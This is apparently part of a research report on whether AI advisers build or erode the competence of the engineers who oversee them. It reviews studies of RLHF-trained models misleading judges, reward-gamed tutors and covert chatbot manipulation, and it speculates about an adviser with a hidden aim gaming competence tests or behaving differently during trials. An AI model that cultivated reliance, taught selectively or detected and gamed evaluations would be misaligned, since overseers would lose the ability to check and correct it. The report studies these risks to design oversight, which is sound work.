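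Oberman calls the equation a caricature, so the exact numbers matter little. The result does depend on the assumption that reliance raises approval, because without it the adviser never cultivates. There is some evidence for this assumption. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand and were more common in personal matters such as relationships than elsewhere. The finding is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that reliance causes approval, least of all among professional reviewers.

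### What a cap and a reset achieve

Many safety checks examine a system once, before anyone uses it. Oberman proves that such a check can't limit the eventual loss of control, because each message can look harmless while reliance keeps growing. Oberman then considers two safeguards that operate throughout the relationship.

A cap keeps reliance below a fixed level whatever the adviser does. A company could impose one by hiding the adviser's output on a random 80% of plans, so that engineers could follow it on at most 20%. This limits how much control the engineer can lose from then on, but the guarantee can be weak. With a cap of 5% and γ = 0.9, Oberman's bound allows the person to lose up to half of everything at stake, because one diverted choice can affect all later ones.

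The adviser still has reason to encourage reliance up to the cap, and the cap can't undo harm. Suppose the adviser recommends permanently deleting the records in every review, and the engineer follows its advice 10% of the time. The chance that the records survive 20 reviews is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

A reset returns reliance to its starting level after a set number of rounds. In the example above, a reset every fifteen rounds removes the reason to cultivate, since the adviser would never regain what it gave up to do so. But a reset doesn't limit how much influence the adviser can gain between resets. If η were 0.1 instead of 0.01, reliance could reach 77% by the fifteenth round. Like a cap, a reset also can't restore deleted records.

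Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, which is easier to carry out on the AI than on the engineer. Deleting the adviser's record of past conversations would stop it tailoring messages to one person, but the engineer could easily go on accepting its advice out of habit. Rotating engineers or having them work for a time without the adviser might come closer to what the model requires. The model leaves out the loss of skills through disuse, and neither safeguard restores those skills. Both safeguards also limit good advice as well as bad.

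### Overseers who form their own plans

The person in Oberman's model either follows the advice or acts as if the adviser had never spoken. Oberman acknowledges that the model omits a third response, using the advice to form one's own plan. For example, a driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a different route. Oberman proves that people who can do this do at least as well as people who can't, so the model's upper limits overstate their losses.

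A boost would act on this missing response. The following example is an inference from the model that Oberman doesn't analyse. Suppose a lesson permanently lowers the engineer's reliance by one percentage point. With the numbers above and no limit on how long the relationship lasts, the adviser loses 0.19 in later approval, the same amount it would have gained by raising reliance by a point. If the lesson also lowers immediate approval by 0.1 because it takes effort, the engineer's better judgement has to add at least 0.29 to later approval to make teaching worthwhile for the adviser. That might happen if engineers saw the results of their decisions and credited the adviser with the improvement. It is unlikely if they rate each reply on how much work it saved them.

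Adding lessons would also make reliance a worse measure of influence. An engineer who ignores every recommendation has an ε of zero, but may still use a check the adviser taught to judge every plan. A cap wouldn't limit this influence, and a reset wouldn't remove it unless the engineer also forgot the lesson.

In both models, a long horizon is dangerous because a patient policymaker protects a useful bias and a patient adviser builds reliance. An adviser that treats every review as its last has no reason to cultivate reliance. But unless boosts are free and instant, as Hertwig and Ryall assume, it has no reason to teach either, because teaching takes effort now and the benefit comes in later reviews.

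### Training by human approval

Experiments have examined part of this argument by testing whether an AI that learns from approval becomes more convincing without becoming more accurate. The best known is reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually using a second model that predicts the ratings.

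Wen and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then judged the outputs, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. After the training, they approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. They also accepted more of the wrong ones:

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
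|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Predicted judgements of answers to such questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented or selected evidence for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests people tried. In a comparison run that rewarded true correctness, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

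Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The model that assigned the rewards was never given the stories, so it could respond only to how plausible an argument sounded. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately to represent hurried human judges, but the original paper didn't mention this.

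Chandna and colleagues reran the story-question experiment that used a reward based on chatbot users' preferences, this time with the full stories and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model had gained reward while losing accuracy. When they shortened the stories again, the newer model learned little, but the original problem didn't return. They didn't rerun the human study or the other two experiments.

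The original figures are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary training does. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. Their rerun suggests that approval works well as a reward when the model can find the right answer and whatever assigns the reward can check it. However, overseers of advanced AI will often be unable to check its answers.

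### Rewarding unaided performance

If approval gives an adviser the wrong incentive, developers could instead reward it for how well the overseer later performs without its help. Nobody seems to have trained an adviser for overseers this way, but researchers have trained AI mathematics tutors on similar rewards, using a small language model as the student.

An AI adviser's incentive to build competence depends heavily on how competence is tested. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, rewarded a tutor when the student could solve the problem after their conversation. The student could still see the conversation, so the easiest way to earn the reward was to state the answer. Without a penalty for doing so, the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, and the student's success rate rose by 36.2 percentage points. A strong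 penalty cut giveaways to 5.4% of conversations but also reduced the student's gain to 21.2 points.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, made the test closer to unaided performance. After the lesson, the student had to solve a new problem of the same kind, with the tutor's words hidden and only its own notes visible. The reward was the share of possible improvement that the student achieved:

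Learning gain = (success after − success before) / (1 − success before)

A student who went from 40% to 70% would have a gain of 0.3 / 0.6, or one half. Giving away the solution no longer increased this gain, but a tutor trained on the gain alone still gave it away in 61% of conversations. Doing so didn't lower the gain either, so training didn't remove the habit. Macina and colleagues therefore also required the tutor to be factually correct and not to give away the solution. With these requirements, the tutor asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often.

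For overseers, a reward of this kind would prevent many of the problems the two models predict. Removing the engineer's biases would raise the adviser's reward, so leaving them in place would have no option value. The adviser would earn nothing from the engineer's reliance on it, because it would be absent during the test. The misleading backup lesson would also score badly, provided the test included plans that wipe their own backups.

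However, the reward would have to replace approval. If developers gave each half the weight, the approval that a message cultivating reliance loses at first and the approval it gains later would both count half as much. The adviser would still gain by cultivating reliance, unless reliance also harmed the engineer's unaided performance enough to outweigh the remaining gain.

An adviser could also game the reward, most simply by teaching only what the test covers. If the test includes many plans with missing backups but none with altered access rights, the adviser has no reason to mention access rights. An adviser with a hidden aim could teach everything on the test well but stay silent about the one kind of plan it wants engineers to approve, if the developers left that kind off the test because they didn't know about it.

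The adviser might also influence the starting point from which improvement is measured. Macina and colleagues measured the student's ability before any conversation, so the tutor couldn't gain by making the student worse first. An adviser that works with the same engineer for years affects every measurement after the first. If its reward depends on improvement each quarter, it can get more reward by spreading one useful lesson over four quarters, or by letting a skill fade and then restoring it. Rewarding performance instead of improvement would remove this incentive, but it would also reward an adviser for being assigned to engineers who were already good.

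The developers could also undermine the test by grading engineers' verdicts against the AI's own, because the adviser would then be rewarded most for passing on its blind spots along with its skills. The correct answers need to come from another source, such as old plans with known outcomes.

The timing of the reward is harder to fix. Macina and colleagues found that training stopped their tutor from gradually withdrawing support, because the reward depended on a single problem and the benefit would have come later. Overseers need that kind of teaching, since the aim is for them to manage alone. Rewarding it would mean testing people weeks or months after a lesson, and training an AI on people is slow and expensive. Macina and colleagues used 8,671 pairs of problems and tested the simulated student 16 times after each conversation. If each lesson and its test took an hour together, going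 through those pairs once with human engineers would take more than four years of one person's working time.

Developers can avoid most of that cost by using simulated overseers, as the tutoring experiments did. But the simulated student had no lasting memory, so "learning" meant only that its notes helped it with the next problem. A tutor could score well by getting the student to write good notes, but an engineer who wrote the same notes might still be unable to spot step nine without them.

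## Whether anyone can verify that help builds competence

An adviser may have little reason to teach, or may teach selectively, so a company with a boost-only rule would need a way to check what the adviser's help did. It could start with the simple reversibility test that Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff propose, removing the help to see whether its effect lasts, as a boost's should. They call this a pragmatic rule for sorting policies, and didn't design it to catch an adviser that might benefit from passing it.

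### What the reversibility test gets wrong

Short-term boosts, such as the tree of counts in the sepsis example, fail the test because their effect disappears when the aid is removed. Training can also fail if its effect fades. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* describes a five-day game that made players better at recognising misinformation, but the improvement was gone by the follow-up.

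Nudges that form habits pass the test even if they don't build competence. After a year of seeing "hold" preselected on every plan with a deletion, an engineer may keep choosing it by reflex without being any better at telling a dangerous deletion from a harmless one. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff say such a nudge has "turned into a boost", which is generous if the engineer has gained only a habit.

People can also keep a false belief after the help ends, so a lasting effect doesn't prove that they gained competence. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark or more light cells. Some people saw recommendations from a simulated AI, which was right on 50 of 60 samples but always wrong on one type. In the second experiment, which had 199 participants, people with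 the AI misjudged 35% of those samples, compared with 6% for people without it. After the AI was switched off, people who had used it still misjudged 18% of such samples, compared with 5% for the others. They also tended to repeat the AI's mistake on samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, a type the AI had never classified.

About half of the AI's harmful effect persisted in that experiment, and nearly all of it in a third, where the error rate was 37% with the AI and 33% afterwards. The unaided phase followed immediately, so these results don't show that the bias lasts for weeks. Some people may also have needed time to start looking carefully again. But the experiments show why a company shouldn't treat an effect that persists without the AI as proof of competence. They also show how easily an average can hide a problem. In the second experiment, on samples that had a right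 answer, people who had used the AI were about 94% accurate overall without it, compared with about 98% for people who hadn't used it.

A selectively taught skill, such as the backup lesson in the 100-plans example, passes too, because it lasts.

### A stronger set of checks

The five checks below would together catch more of these problems than the reversibility test does alone. Researchers have used versions of each, mostly outside AI oversight. This report combines them, and nobody appears to have tried the full set on overseers.

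| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Performance weeks after the help ends | Gains that depend on the aid | Habits and false beliefs that last |
| Transfer to new kinds of case | Rules that work only on the lesson's examples | Gaps in kinds of case that the testers left out |
| Correction rate on seeded errors | Overseers who repeat the AI's mistakes | Errors unlike those the testers planted |
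| Accuracy on good and bad work separately | Suspicion or leniency that looks like skill | Narrow blind spots that barely change either figure |
| Comparison with overseers taught by another source | Skills that the adviser omitted or damaged | Gaps that both sources share |

The check on later performance keeps the useful part of the reversibility test, which is observing people after the help ends, but measures accuracy instead of behaviour. It needs a comparison group that does the same work without the lesson, because people improve with practice. An engineer's score could rise after a useless lesson because the engineer had reviewed another thousand plans.

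Transfer matters because the next model's plans won't look like the ones in the lesson. Some evidence suggests that AI teaching can transfer. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, a randomised trial, medical students practised simulated brain surgery with an AI tutor and then performed better in a more realistic simulation. But people can also learn something very narrow. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports a training method that made people slightly better at spotting false statements in favour of delaying climate action but didn't help them spot false statements on the other side.

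Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Framing, Judging, Steering*, suggest that skill in judging AI output will transfer poorly between subjects because it depends on knowing the subject, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, a company would have to test its engineers on both access rights and backups, even if the same general lesson covered both.

Testers can place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among an overseer's cases so that a company can measure the correction rate without waiting for the AI to go wrong. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos and then reviewed an AI's ratings of the same videos. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had seeded errors. They disagreed with 44% of the 26 seeded errors that the researchers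 counted as valid, and with 10% of the AI's correct scores.

Noticing an error didn't always change what the experts did. They revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases with a planted error and 17% of the cases where the AI was right. An oversight test should therefore record the final verdict as well as any doubts, because the records are still lost if the engineer writes "not sure about step nine" and then approves the plan.

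### Separating skill from suspicion

An engineer who reversed every AI verdict would have a correction rate of 100% but would get wrong every case the AI got right. To show competence, an engineer therefore has to score well on both seeded errors and cases the AI got right. Testers also need to score safe and unsafe plans separately, because a lesson can simply make people reject more plans of both kinds.

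The Bad News Game, an app meant to help people spot false claims on social media, seems to make players more suspicious of true and false claims alike. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) describes how four student teams repeated an earlier study of the game with more true tweets added. In all four replications, players believed false tweets less, but they also believed true tweets less, to the same or nearly the same extent. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) likewise found no evidence that the game helped people tell true Indian headlines from fake ones. In a study that used only false claims, the extra suspicion would have looked like a success.

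Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to give one answer. A standard measure of that ability is

*d′* = *z*(share of unsafe plans rejected) − *z*(share of safe plans rejected)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The following figures are invented.

| | Unsafe plans rejected | Safe plans rejected | *d′* |
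|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 60% | 10% | 1.5 |
| After a lesson that only raises suspicion | 75% | 20% | 1.5 |
| After a lesson that builds skill | 75% | 10% | 2.0 |

Either lesson leads the engineer to catch 15 more unsafe plans in every hundred, but only the second makes the engineer better at telling safe plans from unsafe ones. The first may still be worthwhile if unsafe plans do far more harm than delays. But it shouldn't count as evidence that the adviser has built competence, since a manager could have got the same result by telling everyone to be stricter.

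### Comparing one teacher with another

None of these checks reveals what a lesson could have covered but didn't. One way to find out is to compare people who learned from different sources. *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* (Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2023) came close to this with the AI surgery tutor. An algorithm had chosen four performance measures for the tutor to teach, including the rate of bleeding. The study compared 23 students who used the tutor with 23 who received no feedback, and with benchmarks from 14 experienced surgeons.

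The tutored students reached the surgeons' standard on all four measures. Another 52 measures changed for them but not for the other students. Some of these changes were good, such as less damage to healthy tissue, but the tutored students also moved their dominant hand more slowly and removed the tumour less efficiently, which took them further from the surgeons' benchmarks. The researchers tested 180 measures without correcting for the number of tests, so chance could account for about nine changes, but hardly for 52.

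A test of only the four taught measures would have missed these unintended side effects. Expert observers who didn't know which students had used the tutor gave the tutored group higher marks for economy of movement. It isn't clear whether the observers overlooked a real loss or the detailed measures exaggerated it.

A company could randomly assign half its engineers to learn from the AI adviser and half to learn from an experienced colleague, then give both groups the same test. If the AI's students did as well as the colleague's on backups but much worse on access rights, the company would know to check what the AI had taught about access rights. The comparison would be less informative if the colleague had learned the job from the same AI.

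### How many cases a test needs

Even a well-designed test needs enough cases. Suppose a company wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the correction rate like the one in Shi and colleagues' data, from 36.7% to 20.6%, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. For independent judgements, the number of cases it needs in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

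= 7.84 × (0.232 + 0.164) / 0.161² ≈ 120

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. All 120 cases have to be ones the AI got wrong, since the correction rate is measured only on the AI's errors. If the company relies on naturally occurring errors, the number of plans it has to review grows quickly as the AI improves.

| AI's error rate | Plans per group to detect a fall from 36.7% to 20.6% | Plans per group to detect a rise from 40% to 48% |
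|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,400 | 12,000 |
| 1% | 12,000 | 60,000 |
| 0.1% | 120,000 | 600,000 |

One engineer reviewing forty plans a day would need twelve weeks for 2,400 plans and about twelve years for 120,000. The last column is for an eight-point gain, the size assumed in the earlier example of a course that paid for itself. Detecting a gain of that size requires about 600 AI errors per group, so a company could easily buy a worthwhile course and never be able to show that it worked.

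These figures are also optimistic, because one engineer's judgements aren't independent. Someone who overlooks one missing backup will probably overlook others. If each engineer judges ten of the AI's errors, and the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.1, the company needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many judgements, or 228 per group, from about 23 engineers.

Blind spots are even harder to find. Suppose an adviser has taught engineers nothing about a kind of plan that makes up 1% of the total. A random test of *n* plans has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of including at least one plan of that kind, so the test needs 299 plans for a 95% chance. For a kind that makes up 0.1%, it needs 2,995. Even then, one example proves little, because a single miss looks like an ordinary slip. To collect 120 examples of the 1% kind at random, the company would need about 12,000 plans.

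### Natural errors and seeded ones

Seeding faulty plans avoids the wait. A company could mix 120 faulty plans with 360 sound ones and have ten engineers review them all in little more than a day, though it would need more plans or more people to allow for the correlation between judgements. The results depend on whether the seeded errors resemble the ones the AI makes.

Making good seeded errors is difficult. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 errors planted in research papers. The first set was so basic that AI models caught the errors immediately. Making harder ones required deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the main measure was calculated. A database plan can have the same kind of fault, such as a missing backup step.

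Other benchmarks for AI reviewers use methods that would also work for people. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measures false alarms by giving reviewers a clean copy of each paper as well as copies with errors. It spreads the errors over three copies so that none has an implausible number. In *Tampered ML* (2026), human reviewers choose the sounder of two experiment designs before learning which one contains the planted flaw, then judge whether the flaw was fair and serious enough to matter. A company could have senior engineers vet its seeded plans in the same way, so that nobody is marked down for missing a harmless flaw.

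Dong and colleagues kept only planted errors that experts could verify from the video. The experts caught 55% of errors that were four points off, compared with 29% of those that were two points off. Errors that testers can confirm are probably easier to catch than many natural ones, so a correction rate on planted errors may overstate how often people would correct natural errors.

AI training could widen this gap. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI errors may not resemble human ones, and that training on human feedback makes work look correct to human judges. The remaining errors would tend to be the ones people miss. Suppose an AI makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and the engineer catches 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 45% overall. If training removes 40 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, the engineer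 catches 13 of the remaining 60, or 22%. The correction rate has roughly halved although the engineer's skill hasn't changed, and a test built from the old mix of errors would still show 45%.

Natural errors are worth recording even when they are too rare for a statistical test. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies log each defect in AI-generated work, whether it was found during or after review, and how much AI had helped the reviewer. If the log showed that engineers keep missing the same kind of defect, testers could deliberately insert more defects of that kind. But the log omits defects that nobody finds, so a clean log may mean either that the engineers are skilled or that nobody is catching the defects.

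The test also needs to match conditions at work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. An engineer who can reject a plan with one click in the test may hesitate at work, where a rejection means writing a report and arguing with the agent's owner. Engineers who know that a quarter of the test's plans are faulty will also check more carefully than they do at work.

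*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests placing seeded flaws throughout AI agents' activity and measuring the share that neither AI monitors nor people catch. This is more realistic, but someone has to make sure that no seeded deletion can actually run. The share measures how well the whole system works, but it is a weaker measure of the reviewers' own skill, because they mostly see what the monitors pass on.

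### When nobody is sure of the right answer

All these tests need known right answers. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty candidate datasets for their study of AI help and kept eight. They required at least 90% of the reference answers to be correct, but this still leaves a serious problem when the AI is very accurate.

Suppose an AI correctly approves or rejects 95% of plans, and the answer key is right 90% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the AI's. The AI disagrees with the key on 14% of the plans. On 4.5% the AI is wrong and the key is right (0.05 × 0.90), and on 9.5% the AI is right and the key is wrong (0.95 × 0.10). So about two-thirds of the AI's apparent errors are errors in the key. A perfect overseer would correct only the AI's real errors, for a measured correction rate of 32%. An overseer who learned to match the key would get a higher measured rate but judge the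 plans less accurately.

Seeding avoids this problem for the planted flaws because the testers know what they changed, but they can only plant flaws they have thought of. For a new kind of deception, or a research plan whose result won't be clear for years, nobody may know what to plant or how to grade the answers. These are the cases where a company would most want to know whether AI help had improved its overseers.

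An adviser might also behave differently if it could tell a trial from ordinary work. It could give complete lessons to the engineers in the trial and selective ones to everyone else later. Testing the engineers after the adviser has gone doesn't solve this, because the adviser may have recognised the trial while it was teaching. The company could make the trial harder to recognise by teaching everyone in the normal way and then choosing at random whom to test. It would also have to repeat the tests, because one good result is weak evidence about next year's lessons or an updated model.

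### Tools that flag manipulation

A company could try to expose steering as it happens, instead of testing overseers afterwards. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested DISARM, an interface that does this during a conversation with a chatbot. They instructed the chatbot to push people towards a harmful goal without revealing it, for example by encouraging someone who asked about managing money to take large risks. After the chatbot's third reply, people with DISARM saw a notice that it could be manipulative. The interface then tagged each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking on a tagged reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, and described the hidden incentive behind it.

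The experiment's 488 participants rated how true a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Their beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. People with DISARM also rated the chatbot as less ethical and its advice as more biased.

The result is impressive, but it depended on information that an overseer wouldn't normally have. The chatbot had to choose its tactic and incentive before writing each reply, and DISARM took its tags from that plan. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, an AI classifier's agreement with two human annotators was at most 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49.

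DISARM has features of both a boost and a nudge. It gives people a reason to doubt a particular phrase and leaves the decision to them, which makes it a short-term boost or, in Sunstein's terms, an educative nudge. Its explanations of tactics might also teach a lasting skill. But a tag pushes people away from the advice it marks, and an adviser that controlled the tags could use them to discredit a sound warning. In an earlier round of interviews, none of the 12 participants rejected a tag outright, which is reassuring when the tags are accurate but suggests that people might not resist false ones.

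The experiment can't show whether DISARM built competence, because it lasted one session and the tags were always present. With no honest chatbot for comparison, it also can't show whether people learned to recognise manipulation or came to distrust everything the chatbot wrote, as players of the Bad News Game seem to have done with tweets. After the researchers revealed the chatbot's purpose, belief that AI assistants in general have users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had used DISARM, which hints at wider distrust. A better test would include honest and manipulative chatbots, with and without tags, and then conversations without tags some weeks later.

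Simpler warnings can help people resist an AI's errors without rejecting its good advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated their tissue-sample task with new students. Students told beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misjudged 13% of the samples it always got wrong, compared with 29% for students who weren't told. The warned students did no worse on the other samples, although those were easy. In a later experiment, people given the AI and a general warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

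### What a good score can't establish

With enough cases and reliable answers, a company can verify a claim such as "six weeks after this lesson, engineers who took it reject more plans with missing backups, but no more safe plans". It can also detect some kinds of harm. If engineers who learned from the AI repeatedly do worse than their colleagues when judging plans whose approval would benefit the AI, the company has good reason to suspect that the AI steered them, even if it can't prove intent.

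No test score can yet show that the help had no steering purpose. An honest adviser might teach the incomplete backup check because it is easy to learn, while another might teach it to get more plans approved. If their lessons are identical, engineers will do equally well on any test whichever lesson they take. The advisers differ in their reasons for choosing the lesson and for leaving things out of it.

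DISARM could report its chatbot's purpose only because the researchers had made the chatbot record one. An adviser with a hidden aim might write a misleading plan or none, and training may have given it a tendency to steer people that it never states. Until someone can reliably identify such aims, a company can approve a lesson based on its measured effects but can't certify why the adviser chose it.
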